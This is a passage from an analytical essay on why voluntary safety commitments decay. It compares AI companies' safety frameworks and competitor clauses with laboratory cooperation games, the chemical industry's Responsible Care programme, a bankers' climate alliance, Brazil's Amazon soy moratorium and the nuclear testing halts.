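Disapproval also worked better among people who would meet again. Players who could only express disapproval gave an average of 9.0 tokens in fixed groups, but 5.0 when the experimenters reshuffled the groups every round. The AI companies are more like a fixed group, since the same few firms keep meeting, and this gives some support to Trump's prediction that they would police each other.

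But disapproval from one player was usually not enough to make another give more. Players who received more than 15 of the possible 30 disapproval points tended to give more in the next round, and those who received fewer tended to give less. One player could send another at most 10 points, so at least two had to disapprove strongly for the total to pass 15. When points carried fines, a single point was usually enough. Masclet and colleagues call this threshold a conjecture, because something else could explain both the points and the later change in giving. If it is right, one watchdog's complaint about a late safety report will probably do little unless others join in. In the AI cases, most of the complaints have come from outsiders, not from fellow signatories.

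### Choosing a group that punishes

Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) divided 84 students in Germany into seven communities of twelve. Unlike Fehr and Gächter's students, each of these students chose, in each of 30 rounds, between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group whose members could not. One token spent on punishment took three from the target.

In the first round, only 37% of participants chose the group with sanctions, and they earned less than the others. By the last round, 93% had chosen it. Its members then gave 19.3 of their 20 tokens and earned 51.4, while members of the other group gave 3.2 and earned 41.9.

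Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities. In five cities the results met every test the researchers had set in advance. In Oxford and Warsaw the sanctioning group's lead in earnings was too small to be statistically significant, and in Oxford only 64% of players had joined the sanctioning group by the end. Even so, contributions in the last round were far higher with sanctions than without in all seven cities.

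AI companies may be going through a similar change of mind, since OpenAI and Amodei have both asked for stricter laws. A player who accepts the risk of a fine knows that the other players face it too, and a company that has paused alone may come to value that assurance.

But joining a safety agreement is much less attractive for an AI company than joining the sanctioning group was for the students. The tokens that members of that group contributed went only to the group, so anyone who stayed out missed the gains. A company outside a safety agreement still benefits when its rivals prevent an accident, and it can release its models sooner than they do. It is in the position of the free rider who gets 44 tokens, and nobody in the agreement can fine it.

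### Promises that other people see broken

Players in the public goods game make no promises, so their falling contributions are only a rough model for promises that decay. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Trust in Declaration-Based Exchange*, studied explicit promises in a different game with 246 people in Hangzhou. A sender received 10 yuan and chose how much to pass on, and the experimenters tripled that amount. Two candidates each stated how much of the money they would return. In some rounds the sender chose between them after seeing their statements, and in others a computer picked one at random. The statement was binding for some participants, while for the rest the chosen candidate could return less than stated.

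| How the candidate was chosen | Statement binding? | Average stated return (yuan) | Average actual return (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | No | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| By the sender | No | 8.8 | 5.4 |
| At random | Yes | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| By the sender | Yes | 10.1 | 10.1 |

Competition more than doubled both what candidates promised and what they delivered, even without enforcement. This somewhat supports Anthropic's hope for a race to the top, at least where customers can compare companies' promises and choose accordingly. But when promises were not binding, candidates delivered only a little over 60% of what they promised, with or without competition.

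The effect also faded. Over five rounds, actual returns fell when candidates competed with non-binding promises and rose when the promises were binding. Senders adjusted their trust according to the returns they received and how far candidates had kept their word. Five rounds is a short test, and the experiment measures how broken promises affect the people who relied on them. The public goods games are better evidence of how one person's failure to cooperate affects others' willingness to do so.

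Candidates promised a smaller share of the money when their promises were binding. Similarly, after California's law, Anthropic's compliance framework was thinner than its voluntary policy. But when candidates competed, they returned a larger share under binding promises (52%) than under non-binding ones (33%). A modest binding promise can therefore deliver more than a generous voluntary one, though no comparable figures exist for the two Anthropic documents.

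### From students to AI companies

The schedules that Fischbacher and Gächter's students filled in resemble the competitor clauses in safety frameworks, since both set out what someone will do depending on what others do. Anthropic's current policy is less forgiving than most of the schedules, because the students responded to the average of the other three players, whereas Anthropic has no duty to delay if even one close rival has weaker safeguards. If every company followed that rule, all of them could drop at once to the level of the least careful one. OpenAI's clause should hold up better, because OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the rival it is responding to. Companies may also match one another without any written clause, as the series of companies lifting their bans on military use suggests.

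Companies know little about one another's safeguards, whereas the students saw after each round exactly how much their group had contributed. Better monitoring without penalties could speed up the decay of commitments if it revealed widespread neglect. In Fischbacher and Gächter's sessions, players nearly always expected others to give more than they did, and in the simulations contributions fell faster when players updated their expectations immediately. Monitoring could also reassure a company that wrongly suspects its rivals of cheating.

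In other ways, real companies have better conditions for cooperation than players in the laboratory. They have names and reputations, which Fehr and Gächter deliberately removed from their experiment. They can negotiate, and Masclet and colleagues note that players contribute more when they can talk before each round. Competition between companies also has no announced last round. But a company that expects to reach runaway AI progress first may feel that it is in the last round, and would then care less about future retaliation from rivals.

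The stakes are harder to compare. Fehr and Gächter's students earned about $32 for two hours, while a long pause could cost an AI company billions. An angry student could punish someone immediately for a few tokens, but a company's response would need approval from executives who may be pleased that a rival's reputation has suffered. None of these experiments tested organizations or such large sums.

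The students also could not change the rules of the game. An AI company can rewrite its safety framework, which is close to letting a student keep 15 tokens and count them as contributed.

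## The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The laboratory games tested students for an hour or two, whereas the American chemical industry tried cooperation without punishment for about fifteen years. Researchers have been able to check the results using a federal register of toxic emissions.

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Soon afterwards, another Union Carbide plant leaked in West Virginia. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. According to the industry's own polls, only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies, so accidents at careless companies also hurt the reputations of careful ones.

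The industry's main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council), responded with a program called Responsible Care, which it adopted in 1988 and its members ratified in October 1989. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had versions of it, according to a case study by Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. Trade associations rarely try to regulate their members' environmental practices. Nash compared several that did and found such associations only in industries that the public saw as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control.

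### A promise without a number in it

Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care, which consisted of ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. The codes required certain procedures and specialists but set no performance targets. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but no particular amount. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could comply by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices.

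Each company graded its own progress once a year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association. Nobody from outside checked it. The association's policy was to expel members who persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had never expelled one. In 1998 a board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason for the lack of expulsions, since it limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement.

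The association relied on embarrassment instead. It held thousands of meetings a year, some of them between chief executives, where leading companies could put pressure on those that lagged. This pressure resembled the disapproval points in the laboratory games, and the people involved would keep meeting.

### Members' and non-members' emissions

In a study published in 2000, King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They took their data from the Toxic Release Inventory, to which American factories above a certain size must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Only 130 of the companies belonged to the program in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. The other companies served as the comparison group.

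Some chemicals do far more harm per pound than others, so King and Lenox weighted each according to the smallest spill that must be reported to the authorities. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They also compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant of its size in its branch of the industry.

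Total weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, but the association's members did not lead the improvement. King and Lenox estimated how fast companies cut their emissions before and after the program began. The table gives their company-level estimates as differences, in percentage points a year, from non-members' pace in 1987–89.

| | 1987–89 | 1990–96 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
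| Non-members | 0 | +10.8 | +10.8 |
| Members | −1.9 | −0.2 | +1.7 |

Before Responsible Care, members and non-members improved at about the same pace. Afterwards, non-members' pace rose by 10.8 points and members' by only 1.7, leaving members 9.1 points behind. The true gap could plausibly be from about 2 to 17 points, and the period measured before the programme is very short.

King and Lenox were cautious about concluding that the program made members worse. Relative to similar plants, members' emissions improved more slowly than non-members', but the difference was not statistically significant once they controlled for fixed differences between companies. Their models explained only a few percent of the variation in improvement, partly because a plant's emissions tend to drop suddenly when it installs new equipment and then stay flat for years. They were more confident that the program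 had not made members improve faster.

They suggested that Responsible Care may have helped non-members more than members, by drawing attention and pressure from environmental groups and regulators to companies that had made no commitments.

### Who joins, and why

King and Lenox also found that members were dirtier to begin with. In 1990 a company was more likely to be a member if it emitted more than expected for its size and line of business, and if it worked in a dirtier branch of the industry.

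Economists call this adverse selection: a scheme attracts the participants its organizers least want, as when people who expect to fall ill are the keenest to buy health insurance. A company with dirty plants gains most from joining because membership makes it look like its cleaner competitors. After an accident, it can also point to its membership as evidence that it wasn't negligent. Membership helps in these ways only while outsiders can't tell good members from bad ones. A program without checks is also open to shirking, which economists call moral hazard, where a company makes less effort after joining because nobody is looking, whether or not it joined in good faith.

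The evidence that members were heavy polluters is stronger than the evidence that they joined to shield themselves from criticism. Big companies with well-known names were also more likely to belong, and they had good reputations to protect. King and Lenox did not find that dirty companies rushed to join after 1990 or that clean ones left. Most of the early members had probably joined the association before it made Responsible Care a condition of membership, and an association that lobbies against regulation will naturally attract heavy polluters.

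Responsible Care's effect on pollution is hard to measure because companies choose whether to join. If those that find it difficult to cut pollution are the ones that join, members may pollute more than nonmembers even if the program helps them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* addresses this by using reasons to join that are unrelated to the plant being studied. For example, if neighbors and regulators in New Jersey press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, Dow has more reason to join, and joining also makes its Louisiana plant a member. Pressure in New Jersey shouldn't directly change the Louisiana plant's pollution, so if that plant then pollutes more or less than similar plants outside the program, membership is the likely cause.

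This doesn't work for companies with only one plant, so for those Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used other predictors, such as whether the company had belonged to the association before the program began and how many plants in the same line of business were members.

In the 2013 version of the study, which covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the program. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of that decline.

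The size of that figure is somewhat doubtful. In an earlier draft with fewer plants, the main estimates were increases of 3% to 5% in pollution per employee, too small to distinguish from zero, though several variants gave 7% to 9%. The method also assumes that a company doesn't apply what it learns at one plant to another, although Responsible Care was supposed to encourage such sharing. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested their assumptions statistically and found no violation, but they acknowledge that such tests can't prove the assumptions hold.

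The draft still shows how much selection matters. Members' plants appeared to pollute about 20% more per employee, but most of that gap disappeared after the correction, which suggests that the program had mainly attracted companies with a pollution problem. No estimate in either version shows that membership reduced pollution on average.

### Was there anything to decay?

The pollution evidence suggests that the program had a weak effect from the start, so follow-through had little room to fall. Members improved no faster in the program's first seven years than they had before it. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also estimated the effect separately for different groups of years between 1990 and 2001, and found no period in which membership significantly reduced pollution.

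Openness was also poor from the start, though it may have improved. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign organization, telephoned 192 member plants with nine questions about policies that the program required them to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58% responded and 17% of those answered every question, which is about one in ten of the plants called. When the group repeated the survey in 1998, a quarter of the plants were able and willing to give the information. That is an increase if the two results are comparable.

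Accidents are the exception. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) used similar data for 1988 to 2001 and found that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69% reduction. Matching members with similar non-members gave a second estimate of 0.66 per 100. The smaller figure is more plausible, since Li and colleagues later counted only about 0.7 accidents per 100 plants a year in the whole industry, although their sample was different and began later.

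The same two researchers found that the program failed to reduce pollution but improved safety. Li and colleagues offer a good explanation for the difference, which is that safety is in a company's own interest. An explosion destroys the company's equipment and injures its staff, while much of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people.

Li and colleagues found no significant reduction in accidents from Responsible Care between 1995 and 2010. This is the best evidence that the programme decayed, but it would show decay only if members had become less careful. Non-members may instead have caught up, as Li and colleagues note, and the federal government had introduced a safety standard for the whole industry in 1992. The data also included only 150 accidents, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

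Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that the harm one company's accident did to other chemical companies grew after Bhopal and shrank once Responsible Care existed. The association wanted to improve both its members' performance and the public's opinion of them, and it could evidently improve opinion somewhat without improving performance much. That reduced the reputational penalty for a weak promise, at least for a while.

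### Outside auditors

The association tightened its program in stages. In 1996 it added a voluntary review by industry peers, who checked whether a company had suitable management systems but did not measure emissions or look for legal violations. In 2002 it announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member. Certification began in 2005, and every member had to complete its first audits by the end of 2007. Companies must renew their certificates every three years.

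Outside criticism probably helped improve the program. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King cites a federal report crediting his and Lenox's work with a direct role. When the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) described the findings, the association replied that it had already replaced the old codes. But not every change brought in more outsiders. Gadfly's *Environmental Ethics*, a critical essay, reports that the association abolished the program's public advisory panel in 2000 and its successor in 2006.

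Much of what the program originally promised had also become compulsory. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) cites an estimate that laws and regulations covered 13% of the program's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002. Companies that had already met the codes saw little reason to go further, and the association needed new commitments.

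*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members before and after the audits with non-members over the same years. It covered 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) found no discernible effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. The 2014 paper also cited an early version of the emissions study as evidence that certification reduced members' pollution, but the published version doesn't support that claim.

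Audits may have failed to help because they certified that a company had a system for setting goals and tracking progress, while the standard set no limit on emissions. A company could therefore be certified and still pollute heavily. Similarly, the external auditors under the White House accord of 2026 are to assess AI companies' controls.

There is some evidence on the other side from ISO 14001, the international environmental management standard on which the association modelled its certificates. The two studies that Vidovic and colleagues consider the most systematic both found that certified plants cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. But companies choose whether to seek ISO 14001 certification, whereas Responsible Care required certification of all its members, including those that would never have sought it. Even careful studies may not fully correct for that difference.

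### When companies do police themselves

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied when self-regulation works, using American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Under an Environmental Protection Agency audit policy, companies that look for their own violations and report them can receive lower penalties. A company that uses the policy signals that it will police itself, and Short and Toffel examined which plants then improved their compliance.

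Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched both them and their competitors. Oversight of competitors matters because managers have less reason to fear that being careful will put their plant at a disadvantage if they know inspectors also visit competing plants.

Plants were also more likely to follow through if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. This is probably consistent with the first result because threats and inspections act at different times. A threat made before the promise brings in companies that only want the threat to go away, which is adverse selection again, while inspections afterwards make it harder for any company to forget what it promised. Short and Toffel's own explanation is that heavy-handed threats can undermine a company's sense that it ought to comply.

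Plants with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to keep their promises. Voluntary promises are therefore least likely to reform the companies that worry regulators most. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can add to ordinary enforcement but can't replace it.

The American nuclear industry combined self-regulation with a government regulator. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute was backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice gave the commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Chemical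 companies had no such regulator behind their codes. They were also more numerous than the nuclear operators and competed harder, so the regulator may not fully explain the difference.

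## A bankers' climate alliance and a soy traders' moratorium

Like the chemical companies, many of the world's big banks and Brazil's main soy traders made environmental promises jointly with their competitors. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance closed in October 2025, after four years. The main signatories of the Amazon Soy Moratorium left it in January 2026, after more than nineteen years. No law required anyone to join either pact or stay in it, but the soy traders could use satellites to identify farmers who broke the moratorium's rule, and they controlled enough of the market to penalize them.

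### The bankers' four years

The alliance started in April 2021 with 43 banks, under the finance arm of the UN Environment Programme. At its peak it had nearly 150 members, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). They held more than 40% of the world's banking assets, according to Mexico Business News' *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down* (2025). Members promised to bring the emissions from their lending and investments to net zero by 2050 and, according to Washington Examiner's *International climate banking alliance calls it quits after defections*, had to align their financing with limiting global warming to 1.5°C. Each bank set its own interim targets and reported its own progress, and a bank that missed a target risked little beyond embarrassment.

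The alliance came apart in ten months:

- 6 December 2024: Goldman Sachs left.
- By 7 January 2025: Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan had followed, so the six largest American banks were all out.
- Later in January: Canada's biggest banks left.
- March: several Japanese banks left, starting with Sumitomo Mitsui.
- April: the remaining members loosened the rules.
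- July and August: HSBC left, then Barclays and UBS.
- Late August: the alliance suspended its work and asked members to vote on its future.
- 3 October: members voted to keep only the alliance's guidance for banks, and it shut the same day.

The April change removed the duty to align with 1.5°C. Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025) describes the new guidance as more flexible about climate targets. Three of Europe's largest banks still left afterwards, which suggests that banks were not leaving because the old target was too strict. Grogan-Fenn's *Zeroing Out* (2025) links the August suspension to these later departures. Most members never left, but those that did included the biggest lenders in several countries.

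### Antitrust threats and the first to leave

Antitrust law mostly leaves a company free to choose its own customers and suppliers. It is much stricter when competitors agree on whom to refuse, because cartels also rely on agreements between competitors. A coal mine that loses one bank's lending can borrow from another, but it may have to close if all the banks agree to stop lending to coal mines.

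On 27 November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued the giant fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used climate groups to hold down coal production. Goldman Sachs left the bankers' alliance nine days later. Some American lawmakers also alleged that membership itself broke antitrust rules (Insurance Journal, *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members*, 2025), but no court ever ruled that it did.

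Singapore Law Watch's *Regulators, industry groups may need to fill gap left by closure* (2025) attributes the first departures to fear of antitrust suits and says departures sped up once President Trump took office. But all six American banks had left before his inauguration, so they were reacting to what they expected from his administration and its allies.

The first bank to leave may have mattered more than its size suggests. Suppose six banks are under the same pressure, and each will leave once a certain number of the others have left. The first bank needs no earlier departures, the second needs one, and so on up to five. The first bank leaves, which is enough for the second, and soon all six are out. But if the second bank needs two departures instead of one, nobody follows the first, even though the group's overall willingness to leave is almost the same.

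The real banks' departures fit this pattern, but a simpler explanation also fits, in which all the banks faced the same threat and some took longer to decide. The same difficulty arose when companies retreated from their bans on military uses of AI. A sister group for fund managers gives slightly better evidence that one departure can be enough. It suspended all its activities shortly after BlackRock, its largest member, left in January 2025 (ESG Dive, 2025). In October it stopped asking members to commit to net zero by 2050 (Bloomberg Law, *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals*, 2025).

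Of the six American banks that left the alliance, all but Wells Fargo still had their own climate targets when Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets* (2025) reviewed them. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, judged the five remaining banks' targets too weak to meet global climate goals and said that banks had done little to reduce their fossil fuel financing. If it is right, leaving the alliance could not have reduced the banks' follow-through by much.

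### How the soy traders caught violators

In May 2006 Greenpeace published a report that linked three American grain traders, Cargill, Bunge and ADM, to the destruction of millions of hectares of Amazon forest. It connected their soy to chicken that Europeans ate, and European food companies demanded action. In July two Brazilian trade associations, whose members handled about 90% of the Amazon's soy, announced a two-year moratorium on buying soy from newly cleared land.

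The traders renewed the pact every year or two until 2016, when they extended it indefinitely. They had expected to end it that year because they thought Brazil's own environmental controls would be strong enough. Like the White House commitments of 2023, the pact was meant to last until public rules could replace it.

A working group of traders, environmental organizations and government agencies ran the checks:

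1. Every year it commissioned maps of soy fields in the Amazon.
2. In districts with more than 5,000 hectares of soy, it compared the maps with the government's satellite records of deforestation, looking at clearings larger than 25 hectares.
3. It used a public register of rural properties to find the farm responsible, and put the farm on a list.
4. Traders had to consult the list and refuse soy from any farm on it.

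Independent auditors reviewed the traders' supplier lists every year, according to NewsNation's *Brazil soy industry's exit from moratorium on using Amazon land*. The working group also published an annual report on violations. Rausch notes in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium* that the area the group monitored in 2018/19 contained the equivalent of 98% of the region's soy.

A farmer on the list had few other buyers, because the traders in the pact bought nearly all the soy. Their high market share also limited the adverse selection that weakened the chemical industry's program.

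The traders loosened the rule once. The original pact excluded soy from land cleared after 24 July 2006, and they later moved the date to 22 July 2008 to match Brazil's revised Forest Code. This allowed soy from land cleared between the two dates. The date did not change again before the pact ended.

### What the pact did to deforestation

Gibbs, Rausch and colleagues (2015), in *Brazil's Soy Moratorium*, measured how much soy expansion replaced native vegetation. In the two years before the pact, nearly 30% of soy expansion in the Amazon replaced forest. By 2014 the share was about 1%, although farmers had added 1.3 million hectares of soy. In the Cerrado, the neighboring savanna that the pact did not cover, between 11% and 23% of each year's expansion from 2007 to 2013 replaced native vegetation.

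That comparison doesn't rule out other causes, because the Brazilian government was cracking down on deforestation in the Amazon during the same years. Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues (2020), in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*, tried to separate the pact's effect from the government's. They tracked nearly 280,000 forested points on satellite images from 2002 to 2016 and made three comparisons at once: before and after 2006, the Amazon and the Cerrado, and land suitable and unsuitable for soy. A nationwide fall in soy prices would show up in both regions. Tougher policing in the Amazon would protect forest there whether or not the land suited soy. The pact should mainly protect land in the Amazon that suits soy.

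On soy-suitable land, annual deforestation in the Amazon fell by 0.70 percentage points more than in the Cerrado. On other land, it fell by only 0.13 points more. Subtracting one from the other gives

0.70 − 0.13 = 0.57 points.

In the full model, which estimates everything together, the soy moratorium lowered annual deforestation on the land it targeted by 0.66 percentage points, with a margin of 0.32 either way. That is a cut of about 35%, and it saved roughly 18,000 square kilometers of forest in the pact's first decade. The pact explains about a quarter of the total fall in deforestation on that land between 2002 and 2016.

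The pact applied on paper to the whole Brazilian Amazon, but the working group did not monitor all of it and many farms were not yet on the public register. Heilmayr and colleagues used these gaps, within the state of Mato Grosso, to see what the threat of refusal achieved with and without checks:

| Land covered by the pact | Change in annual deforestation (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Neither monitored nor registered | −0.16 (could be chance) |
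| Monitored by the working group | −1.14 |
| On the public register | −1.15 |
| Both | −1.53 |

Registration had no detectable effect where the pact did not apply. So landowners changed their behavior only when they could be identified and had buyers to lose. Monitored districts differed from unmonitored ones in other ways, since the working group concentrated on districts with a lot of soy, but the pattern is hard to explain if either identification or the threat of losing buyers worked on its own.

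The pact covered only the part of a farm where soy grew, and farmers exploited that. A farmer could illegally clear forest elsewhere on his property, for cattle, say, and still sell his soy. Gibbs and colleagues counted at least 627 soy farms in Mato Grosso that had broken the Forest Code during the pact, while traders had excluded only 115 for breaking the pact itself.

Within those limits, compliance barely declined. Heilmayr and colleagues cite figures in which violations accounted for 1.4% of the Amazon's soy, and the share was below 2% in 2018/19. Meanwhile, deforestation across the whole Amazon doubled between 2012 and 2019. Under President Jair Bolsonaro, who was widely criticized for weakening environmental protection, farm groups pushed harder to end the pact, but the traders stayed in it throughout his term, which ended in 2022.

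### A tax law and a cartel case

Farmers had long complained that the pact was stricter than the law. The Forest Code lets a landowner in the Amazon clear up to 20% of a property, but the traders refused soy from any land cleared after 2008, legally or not. The farmers had a fair point that a handful of companies had agreed among themselves to penalize land clearing that the legislature allowed.

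In 2024 Mato Grosso, Brazil's largest soy-producing state, passed a law denying tax incentives and public land to companies with such buying policies. The Supreme Court (STF) first suspended the law. In April 2025 Justice Flávio Dino partly reversed that decision, letting the ban on tax incentives take effect on 1 January 2026, according to a colleague's vote in the same case (STF, *ADI 7774 MC-REF / MT*, 2025). Tridge (2025), a food-trade data company, put the traders' tax benefits at $840 million from 2019 to 2024, with ADM and Bunge receiving $269 million each.

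At the same time, Brazil's competition authority, CADE, was investigating whether the traders had acted as a cartel, and in 2025 it called the pact "anticompetitive", according to *Revive Brazil's soy moratorium* (de Oliveira, Fearnside and Börner, 2026). In November 2025 Dino froze cases about the pact nationwide until the Supreme Court could rule.

On 5 January 2026, four days after the tax law took effect, Mato Grosso's governor announced that the traders' association, Abiove, and major traders were leaving the moratorium. Reuters reported that Abiove at first said only that it had "initiated talks" on leaving. Its members include ADM, Bunge, Cargill, Cofco and Louis Dreyfus. Amaggi and Glencore, which Abiove does not represent, left too. Abiove pointed out that any company could stay in the pact and give up the tax breaks. By July the pact's website listed no signatories, according to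 Mongabay's *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026).

A trader that stayed would have paid more tax than its rivals and turned away soy that its rivals were now free to buy. Each departure raised the cost of staying for the rest, so the soy pact could collapse as the bankers' alliance did, even though the soy pact had been much stronger.

### After the Supreme Court's ruling

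On 12 August 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the pact was constitutional and ended the CADE cases against it (Richter 2026, *Maioria do Supremo decide validar Moratória da Soja*). It also upheld the states' right to withhold tax breaks. Dino reasoned that companies may buy soy from whomever they like, and that a state need not subsidize their choice. The court's president, Edson Fachin, disagreed about the tax breaks, arguing that a state may not use taxes to penalize companies for protecting the environment more than they have to (Macia 2026, *STF valida moratória da soja, mas mantém restrições*). Three other justices thought CADE should have decided whether the pact was lawful.

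The traders have not rejoined the pact. Abiove welcomed the ruling but referred to the pact in the past tense (Sá Pessoa, 2026, *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy moratorium*). Mato Grosso's soy growers promised to fight any similar agreement. Rondônia, Tocantins and Maranhão have passed similar tax laws, according to Valor International (2026). On 30 November, Garattoni (2026), in *Fim de "moratória da soja" ameaça a Amazônia*, still described the pact as abandoned. The court had removed the cartel case but upheld the tax laws, so the traders' absence suggests that taxes were the bigger obstacle.

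Nobody has yet measured what the collapse did to the forest. Rausch, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium*, forecast an extra 1.4 million hectares of deforestation over ten years, give or take 0.67 million. The forecast extends the 2020 estimate of the pact's effect, so any error in that estimate carries over. One co-author works for WWF-Brazil, which belonged to the pact's working group and took part in the court case. WWF's Swiss branch helped fund the study.

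The paper also reports evidence against the cartel charge. It found no systematic difference between the prices farmers received in areas under the pact and in nearby areas outside it, so the traders do not seem to have used the pact to pay farmers less. Most of the companies that left still have their own public promises to reduce deforestation. Rausch and colleagues expect these to achieve less, because soy from newly cleared land can be sold to whichever buyer is least careful.

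### Why one pact lasted longer

| | Bankers' alliance | Soy moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| Lasted | 4 years | More than 19 years |
| Members' share of the market | More than 40% of banking assets | About 90% of the Amazon's soy trade |
| Rule | Each bank set its own targets | One cut-off date for everyone |
| Outside checks | Mostly the banks' own reports | Satellite maps, farm register, yearly audits |
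| Cost of a violation | Embarrassment | A farmer lost most of his buyers |
| Government pressure | Antitrust threats | Lost tax breaks and a cartel case |

The soy pact's monitoring and penalties probably explain much of the difference, given how little it achieved where farms were neither monitored nor registered. But the penalties fell on the farmers, who had promised nothing, while the traders who had made the promise could leave whenever they liked. The traders stayed because of pressure from customers abroad and because compliance cost little when there was plenty of old pasture on which to plant soy. After nineteen years compliance became expensive, and they dropped the promise within days.

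Governments helped to end both pacts, so a lack of enforcement can't be the whole explanation. The soy traders kept their promise through four years of a hostile president, when doing so didn't raise their taxes. The state of Mato Grosso then passed a law that made them pay more tax if they kept it, much as the Pentagon penalized Anthropic for refusing to drop its limits on military use. The US government has been inconsistent about voluntary commitments. In June 2026, Rausch and colleagues report, the US Trade Representative cited Mato Grosso's law as grounds for a 25% tariff on Brazil, because the law discouraged companies from protecting forests voluntarily. A year and a half earlier, American officials' antitrust threats had helped to drive banks out of the climate alliance.

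Antitrust law could cause AI companies the same trouble. Several of them now say they would pause only if their rivals did too, and some have written competitor clauses to that effect. Prosecutors could attack a joint pause as a cartel, whatever its purpose, because it would be an agreement among competitors to hold back their products. A government could remove this risk by exempting safety agreements or ordering the pause itself, but a government that disliked the pause could use antitrust law to break it up.

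## Halts to nuclear testing

The nuclear powers have twice stopped testing their weapons, although no court could have punished one that continued. The first halt lasted nearly three years, from November 1958 to September 1961. The second began in the early 1990s, and none of the five powers that eventually joined it has openly broken it. The second halt shows that restraint between rivals can last for decades without an enforcer.

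### The halt of 1958 to 1961

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 tests, according to the National Security Archive. In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and concluded that policing a ban was technically possible. President Eisenhower then offered, in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958), to stop American tests for a year from the start of negotiations, "unless testing is resumed by the Soviet Union". He would extend the halt year by year only if an inspection system was working and wider arms control talks were making progress.

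The talks opened on 31 October. Britain and the United States stopped testing, the Americans partway through a series, but the Soviet Union kept testing for a few more days. In *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower said this freed the United States from its offer, but that it would hold back "for the time being" anyway. The Soviet tests then stopped. Within a week, Eisenhower had grounds to use what an AI company would call the competitor clause in his offer, but he chose not to, and the halt survived.

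The terms soon loosened. In August 1959 the United States and Britain extended their halts only to the end of the year, as Time reported. The Soviet government then promised not to test unless the Western powers did, according to The Press' *Atom Tests* (1959). In December, Eisenhower announced in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) that the American promise would expire on New Year's Eve. After that, the United States considered itself free to test and promised only to give notice first.

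It then went more than twenty months without testing, although weapons establishments were pushing hard to resume, according to Project Syndicate's *Nuclear Lessons Unlearned*. It kept to the halt even though almost nothing remained of its promise. Each side probably held back because whoever resumed first would be blamed.

### French tests and the Soviet return

France had not joined the talks or the halt. On 13 February 1960 it exploded its first nuclear bomb in the Algerian Sahara. Atomic Archive puts the yield at 60 to 70 kilotons, at least four times that of the Hiroshima bomb. France carried out three more tests by April 1961.

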